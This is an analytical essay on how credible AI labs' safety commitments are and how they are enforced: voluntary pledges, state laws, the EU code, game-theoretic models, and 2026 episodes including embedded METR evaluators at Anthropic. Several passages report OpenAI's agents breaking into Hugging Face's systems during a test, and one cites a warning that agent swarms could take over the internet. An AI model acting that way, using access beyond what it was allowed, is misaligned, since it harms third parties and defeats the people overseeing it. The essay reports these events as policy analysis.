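Each time a company lowers its safeguards, it sincerely believes that it is still the more careful of the two. It can also argue that its small change adds little to the risk the other has already created. Each move puts the company's level 8 points below its rival's true level, because it underestimates the rival by 10 points and stays only 2 points above that estimate. If the error were smaller than the 2-point margin, neither company could use the clause to go lower.

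Public notice would limit the damage if it included figures that the other company believed. Once Alder announced that it had gone down to 82, Birch would know the true number and could go no lower than 84. Alder would then have no excuse for another cut. But a notice without convincing figures could make things worse, because Birch would know that Alder had lowered its safeguards but would have to guess how far. Advance notice would be better still, since Birch could show that it was really at 90 before Alder changed anything. OpenAI's clause requires public acknowledgment, but not in advance.

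An outside tester could prevent the first move. If the tester measured Birch's safeguards to within 1 point, Alder would learn that Birch was at 89 or better, and the 2-point margin would not allow Alder to go below 90.

| Arrangement | Alder ends at | Birch ends at |
|---|---|---|
| No notice or outside test, after four moves | 66 | 58 |
| Notice with believable figures, after each change | 82 | 84 |
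| Accurate outside test before any change | 90 | 90 |

Outside confirmation prevents only false excuses for lowering safeguards. If Birch really cut its safeguards to 60, an accurate test would confirm it, and Alder could lower its own to 62. To prevent that, Alder would need a minimum level that did not depend on its rivals, which would again make its promise harder to keep.

Outsiders can also confirm some kinds of conduct much more easily than others. Anyone with access to a released model can measure how often it refuses dangerous requests. But OpenAI's duties for a Critical model begin during development, and a rival cannot tell from outside whether a training run has stopped or how well a company guards its unreleased models. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. Those would help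 companies compare released models, but confirming a halt in training would require access to the lab or to the data center where the training takes place.

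## Pledges to governments and the laws that followed

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks and could change them without asking anyone. They and other developers have also made promises to governments, first to the White House in 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A government that receives a promise can at least complain when a company breaks it. Neither set of promises carried a penalty, but legislators in the European Union and three American states have since introduced fines.

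### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming
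2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark audio and images made by AI, so that people can tell where they came from
6. report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short
7. research the risks that AI poses to society
8. use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

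The promises took effect immediately and were to last until regulations covered the same issues. They applied only to new and more powerful models. For the companies that signed in July, this meant models more powerful than any in the industry, so the promises might never have applied to a company that stayed behind its rivals. For those that signed in September, it meant any model more powerful than the company's own best. Both groups promised to test for dangers but did not name a result that would require them to hold a model back.

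No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording, and looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 percent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

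On average, the companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. Some promises had far more public evidence behind them than others:

| Part of a promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
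| Say what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk named in the promise | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight headings, so they could have met their commitments under the other seven without telling anyone. The researchers also gave credit generously. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

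### The Seoul commitments

The promises at Seoul were much closer to a pledge to pause. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that May, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

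The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). The companies would report on their own compliance. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

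METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though the one from Elon Musk's xAI was only a draft. Six others had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That puts the share with a framework at 12 of 20, or 60 percent. The count may include companies that published late, so the share that met the deadline may have been lower. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published nine months after the deadline, still counted eight missing frameworks.

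Publishing a framework was also just one part of the promise. Eight days after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signers had failed to meet every part of it. Those it criticized included Meta and xAI, which both appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks.

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI later scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

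The vagueness makes it hard to say whether anyone has broken the central promise made at Seoul. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, saying it could not commit unilaterally to the level of safety it recommended for the whole industry. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it has not reached a risk it considers intolerable.

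### Whether companies kept the easy promises

Companies seem to have kept the easy and visible promises most often. All sixteen White House signers described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. All sixteen got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but membership alone did not show that they shared anything useful. Publishing a framework is also easier than delaying a model.

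The promise to protect model weights is both expensive to keep and hard to observe, and it had the lowest average score, 17 percent. (The paper also gives the figure as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports work out to 17.) Eleven companies scored zero. Companies may be neglecting what others can't see, but the researchers counted only public evidence. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and would then get the same score as a careless one.

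Marking AI-made audio and images is a better case for comparison, because it takes substantial engineering work and outsiders can check the result. This promise had the highest average score, 92 percent. Half the companies didn't make audio or images, so they met it automatically, but the other half still averaged 84 percent, ahead of every other promise. That suggests that whether outsiders can check a promise matters more than how much work it takes, although many of these companies had also helped develop a shared technical standard, which made the promise easier to keep.

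Rewards for reporting flaws do not fit the pattern. These programs cost a large company little and have to be public to work, yet companies scored 34 percent on average and eight scored zero. Perhaps they were reluctant to offer rewards because strangers might find problems that brought bad publicity, not because of the expense.

It is also unclear whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign scored 69 percent on average, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices already fit the promises better. Leeds similarly argued that leaders mostly form alliances they expect to keep. A high score may therefore show only that a company promised what it was already doing.

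The researchers recommend that companies report, for example six months after making a promise, on what they have done to keep it. These reports would make neglected promises easier to notice, but a company could ignore the recommendation without penalty.

### What the laws require

California was the first American state to give these promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three laws impose their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

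The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose the greatest risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
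|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| **What a company must publish** | Its framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of its framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk; the regulator gets fuller versions |
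| **Is it punishable to depart from one's own framework?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the company thereby breaches the AI Act |
| **How a company may change its framework** | Alone, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | As in California | As in California | Alone, but it must record its reasons and inform the regulator |
| **Who is likely to detect a breach** | Staff, watchdogs, the attorney general | A new state office, the attorney general | An independent auditor, staff, the attorney general | The EU's AI Office, outside evaluators |
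| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that departs from its framework can therefore face a fine even if nobody is hurt. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well it follows the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

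California's chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on employees, who are best placed to know whether a company ran its safety tests properly. A developer may not punish staff who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

New York relies more on officials. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a developer-funded office within the state's financial regulator. The office can write further rules and request more reports. But the law doesn't protect whistleblowers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

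Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include that the developer follow its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

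The European Commission can impose fines, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. Unlike a fine, a recall ends the sales that made an early release worthwhile.

### A $1 million fine and an early release

A law can make breaking a promise less attractive by raising the penalty or the chance of detection. In the invented example used so far, a developer that promised to wait eight weeks gains $50 million for each week it skips, or $400 million if it skips all eight. At that rate, it earns back a $1 million fine in less than three and a half hours.

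Without the law, the developer had a 60 percent chance of being caught and stood to lose $1 billion in customers, staff and goodwill, so its expected penalty was $600 million. The fine raises that to $600.6 million. If the fine were the only penalty, it would have to be about $667 million to deter the developer, or $1.3 billion after a rival's release doubled the gain to $800 million.

Treating each day as a separate violation would not be enough either, because the fines over eight weeks would total at most $56 million in California and $166 million in New York or Illinois.

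Legislators had considered larger fines. California reduced its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York originally set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but then amended them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the larger fines would have been small for a developer like the one in the example, which would earn back $10 million in a day and a half.

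The audit in Illinois could matter much more than the fine. If it raised the chance of detection to 90 percent, the expected penalty would be $900 million, enough to deter the developer even after a rival's release. But audits happen once a year, and people may care less about a breach that is ten months old. If the delay halved the penalty from $1 billion to $500 million, the expected penalty would be $450 million, still enough to deter the developer in calm conditions but not after a rival's release.

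Europe's fines are large enough to matter by themselves. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $900 million. With a 60 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is $540 million, which exceeds a gain of $400 million but not one of $800 million. With a 90 percent chance, it is $810 million, which exceeds both, though the larger only narrowly. These figures assume that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which it may well not do for a first offense.

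The state laws do much less to stop a developer from openly weakening its framework. A developer can change its policy and then has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. On a plain reading, it could release a model under the weaker policy before the public has seen that policy. The laws require an explanation but not the 90 days' notice discussed earlier, so the developer in the example still benefits from an open revision.

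### The first disputes in California

The Midas Project has already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. In the new document, the company said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas, including loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that it then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it has complied and points to the risk assessments it published under the Preparedness Framework, but according to The Midas Project, that framework has no loss-of-control category.

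A watchdog could make this accusation because OpenAI had made a specific, public promise. Anyone could read the documents and see that the tiers were missing.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, an accident far more serious than a missing risk tier. Yet SB 53 did not cover it, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is partly because most categories in the law's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake.

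The attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued the accident anyway. In August he announced a formal investigation, and in late September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet decided whether that is true. But a subpoena can uncover internal records that outsiders would not otherwise see, so an investigation can make detection more likely even where the fine is small.

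That August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its views, because a company already under scrutiny loses little by supporting tougher rules, particularly if they would also bind its rivals.

### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

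The state laws are awkward mainly because they punish companies for breaking rules the companies wrote themselves. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." A company's lawyers can reduce the risk of a fine by making the rules easier to follow. Governments do much the same when they limit alliance treaties to the wars they expect to fight.

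Small fines weaken this objection, because a fine too small to stop a company from breaking a promise also gives it little reason to weaken the promise. But the company also risks a lawsuit, which is expensive to defend and may expose embarrassing documents, and a court's finding that it broke its own safety rules would carry more weight than a critic's accusation. Larger fines would make a strict promise more believable, but would also give companies more reason not to make one.

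Developments in 2026 are consistent with the objection but do not prove it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and replaced some firm commitments with public goals. But it mainly cited competition, and nothing it published shows that the law was a factor. OpenAI left its promise to halt development at the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework and wrote a separate document for regulators. If a court treated only the second document as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break that promise without violating its legal duty to follow its framework. But the document for regulators added a category for loss of control, so it was not just a weaker version of the older one.

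A weaker promise can also be worth having if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose that, without a law, a developer promises eight weeks of safeguards before each release but keeps its word only 40 percent of the time and otherwise provides none. The public gets an average of 3.2 weeks. If an enforceable law leads the developer to promise only four weeks but keep its word 95 percent of the time, the public gets an average of 3.8 weeks. If the developer instead promises three weeks and keeps its word just as often, the average is 2.85 weeks, and the public would be better off without the law.

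Supporters of these laws can reply that minimum content rules prevent companies from weakening their promises too much. In the example, if a law required at least six weeks of safeguards, a developer that kept its word 95 percent of the time would provide 5.7 weeks on average, more than in any of the other cases.

The state laws set a different kind of minimum. Under SB 53, a framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, reduces the dangers it finds, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models. But the company only has to describe its approach to each subject, and that approach can be weak. It could set a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it for years, or say that it will "consider" further safeguards when a model does, and neither choice would obviously violate the law.

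New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" should make it harder for companies to be vague, and the new state office may define how much detail is enough. But a detailed promise can still be weak. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies follow their frameworks, but the law doesn't require them to judge whether the frameworks are strict enough.

The European code comes closest to setting a real minimum. A company that signs it must decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the remaining risks meet that standard. The company still proposes the standard, but the AI Office sees the full framework and can challenge it. How well this works will depend on whether the office is willing to tell a powerful company that its standard is too low.

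Under a stricter minimum, legislators or regulators would choose some of the thresholds and safeguards themselves. The federal law that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would move in that direction by letting the government block risky training. But it is hard to know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, warns that acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. It describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims, and says one of the choices the state faces is how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

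Regulators could make that choice gradually. If several companies already delay releasing a dangerous model until a particular safeguard is in place, a regulator can require the rest to do the same with some confidence that it is practical. The requirement would also protect the careful companies from rivals that promise less. But companies that expect their best practices to become compulsory have a reason to leave them out of their published frameworks, so the regulator would need access to their unpublished practices.

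## The labs' joint call for a slowdown and evaluators inside labs

The state laws bind each company mainly to rules it wrote for itself, so a careful company still has to worry that a rival will overtake it. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began asking for limits that would apply to all of those companies. Anthropic also let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could compare its public claims with its internal records.

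### From the employees' letter to a legislative plan

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they had asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the letter. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

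By September, Amodei thought the time had come. In an essay published on September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by the accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

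1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

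The second step would need some kind of standards body to write the common rules and judge whether each company was following them. Otherwise every lab could support "pacing" while deciding for itself what counts as safe enough. In September, OpenAI called for similar coordination through common measurements and shared incident reporting. But Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. He was probably thinking of competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

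The government first responded with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

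On November 30, Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter piece about the plan, lists its five parts:

| Part | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block releases and internal training |
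| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors |
| A speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that states could still pass stricter laws in most areas. September's enthusiasm did not carry over to the detailed plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

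### What the companies committed themselves to

Much of this was support for an idea rather than a promise. An if-then commitment needs a trigger and a promised action, and few of the statements had both:

| Date in 2026 | Statement or action | What it obliges a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees' letter | Nothing; it asks the government for help |
| September 12 | Endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis | Nothing |
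| September 12 | Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators | Give them ongoing access |
| September 29 | White House accord | Set up controls, audits and board oversight, with no legal penalty for failing to |
| November 30 | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Keep a new frontier model out of capabilities research for two weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic's delay of its next model | Nothing further; the company had already chosen to delay |

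The 14-day wait is the clearest commitment with a trigger. It begins when Anthropic finishes training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During those two weeks, Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. The company will have to judge which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. It calls its voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so it can also end them.

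A short wait is more credible than a long one. In the earlier invented example, each week of waiting cost a developer $50 million, or $100 million after a rival had moved, and openly weakening its policy cost it about $300 million. If that penalty is the same for any broken promise, it would deter a developer from abandoning a wait of up to six weeks in calm conditions, but only up to three weeks after a rival's release. The developer would therefore complete a 14-day wait in either case, but not the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, which is a good reason to make the longer wait a legal requirement. However, the penalty for dropping a small "experiment" is probably less than $300 million.

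Anthropic's other steps are better evidence because the company has begun to make sacrifices for them. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to Parekh, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its tools for detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

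Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, although a share price can move for many reasons in one morning. OpenAI had also withheld a model and stopped some training in September, but mostly after accidents with its own agents.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself.

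The dare is not a fair test of sincerity, because a company may truly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, knowing its rivals would take its customers. But Sacks had reason to be suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A company in the lead has more to gain from rules that slow everyone than one trying to catch up. Berkowitz also suggested that the labs' call might be their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms they did not choose.

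The November plan partly addresses the charge. Rules that apply only near the frontier do not burden small startups, and outsiders with the power to block training could hurt Anthropic as much as any other lab. A standards body run by the leading labs would be easier to capture, since its members could approve the safeguards they already had and make newcomers adopt them. It therefore matters more who appoints the testers and sets the thresholds than whether Amodei's motives are pure.

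### A model of mutual commitment

Labs that would not slow down alone may still do so together. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues examined this in a 2022 paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, developers race to be first with a valuable AI system. Safe developers pay for precautions and move more slowly than unsafe ones, which risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

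To illustrate, suppose that cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the prize is large enough to make other costs negligible, one developer's expected gain, adjusted for speed, is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The developer gains more by cutting corners, whatever the rival does. But if both cut corners, each gets 0.375 instead of the 0.5 each would get if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same term for the labs' position in July.

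Han and colleagues add a stage before the race in which developers can agree to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if all of them accept it. The other signatories or an institution then punish any developer that accepts and cuts corners. In the example, any punishment greater than 0.25 makes a developer better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. Developers don't gain by refusing to sign either, because without an agreement both cut corners and get 0.375 each.

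The model's main result is that voluntary commitments backed by punishment led to the socially better outcome in all the short races the researchers considered. Punishing every developer that moved fast, whether or not it had committed to safety, did not always do so. If the chance of disaster in the example were only 10 percent, two fast developers would get 0.675 each, more than the 0.5 they would get by being safe, so a regulator that punished all speed would make them worse off. The model lets developers refuse to commit because they will refuse mainly when the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile, and a regulator may not know when that is.

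This reasoning has a serious weakness when applied to powerful AI, because the example counts only the developers' own payoffs, and in a disaster they lose only what they stood to gain. A 10 percent chance of disaster might be acceptable to two companies but not to the people it would harm. Unless developers bear most of the damage they cause, then, refusal is not a good guide to what society should accept.

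The labs' statements in 2026 also left out the penalty that makes the agreement in the model work. Neither the September endorsements nor the accord set one for a company that races ahead. Amodei's November essay describes a milder form of peer pressure. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. This rewards good conduct but does little to stop a company from breaking an agreement when it stands to gain a lot.

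### What METR saw at Anthropic

Punishing a breach also requires someone to notice it. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

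The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

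METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. One important piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
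|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR guessed AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further.

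Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress would defeat the purpose of a slowdown, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same information secret.

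### The August risk report

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two, the threshold in its policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic thought, however, that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

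In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

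The public statement may have been literally true, but it understated how close the company was to the threshold. A sharp threshold encourages this kind of reporting because a company can describe both 1.97 and 1.2 as below two, even though 1.97 is much more concerning. An outside evaluator can object much more easily if they see the number itself, not just whether it is below the threshold.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had already said publicly that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. METR's part in Anthropic's decision is unclear, because Anthropic attributed the finding partly to its own forecasts.

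An earlier review had a more direct effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence, and expected the company to revise the public report. Evaluators can therefore get a company to correct its account of a danger, but that does not mean they can get it to stop.

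### Who controls the evaluators

Anthropic's power over what METR may publish has varied between reviews:

| Review or agreement | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, October 20 | The internal Risk Report only | Veto publication or redact any part; it did neither |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 5 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information; it redacted most of the key evidence |
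| Terms announced October 15 | Employee-like access | Redact only narrow categories agreed in advance, with no veto |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give the terms of the October review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to do the work before the new arrangement existed. The November assessment also began before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain why the company's right to redact was so broad. Under the new terms, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a useful protection because a company that hides an embarrassing result risks an accusation from people who have seen it.

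Redaction can still weaken a promise. In the earlier invented example, raising the chance of detection from 60 to 90 percent was enough to keep the developer to its promise even after a rival's release. An embedded evaluator could achieve this by catching three-quarters of the breaches that outsiders would miss. But if the developer can redact half of what the evaluator finds, the chance falls to 75 percent. The expected penalty is then $750 million, less than the $800 million gain, so breaking the promise is profitable again.

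Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, so the company can presumably end it. Doing so would look bad, but no state law yet requires embedded evaluators, and even Illinois's annual audits do not begin until 2028. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But METR depends on Anthropic for the access that makes its work valuable, which gives it some reason to avoid a quarrel. METR still criticized the February and August reports, so this dependence does not seem to have silenced it.

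Amodei describes the job of METR's evaluators as verifying that Anthropic keeps its commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess how its models behave. Anthropic is not obliged to act on their findings. Unlike the garrison in Berlin that Schelling described, their presence doesn't commit anyone to respond if they see a commitment broken. Amodei's proposed law would go further by letting licensed testers block training based on what they find.

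### Whether a joint pledge would be believed

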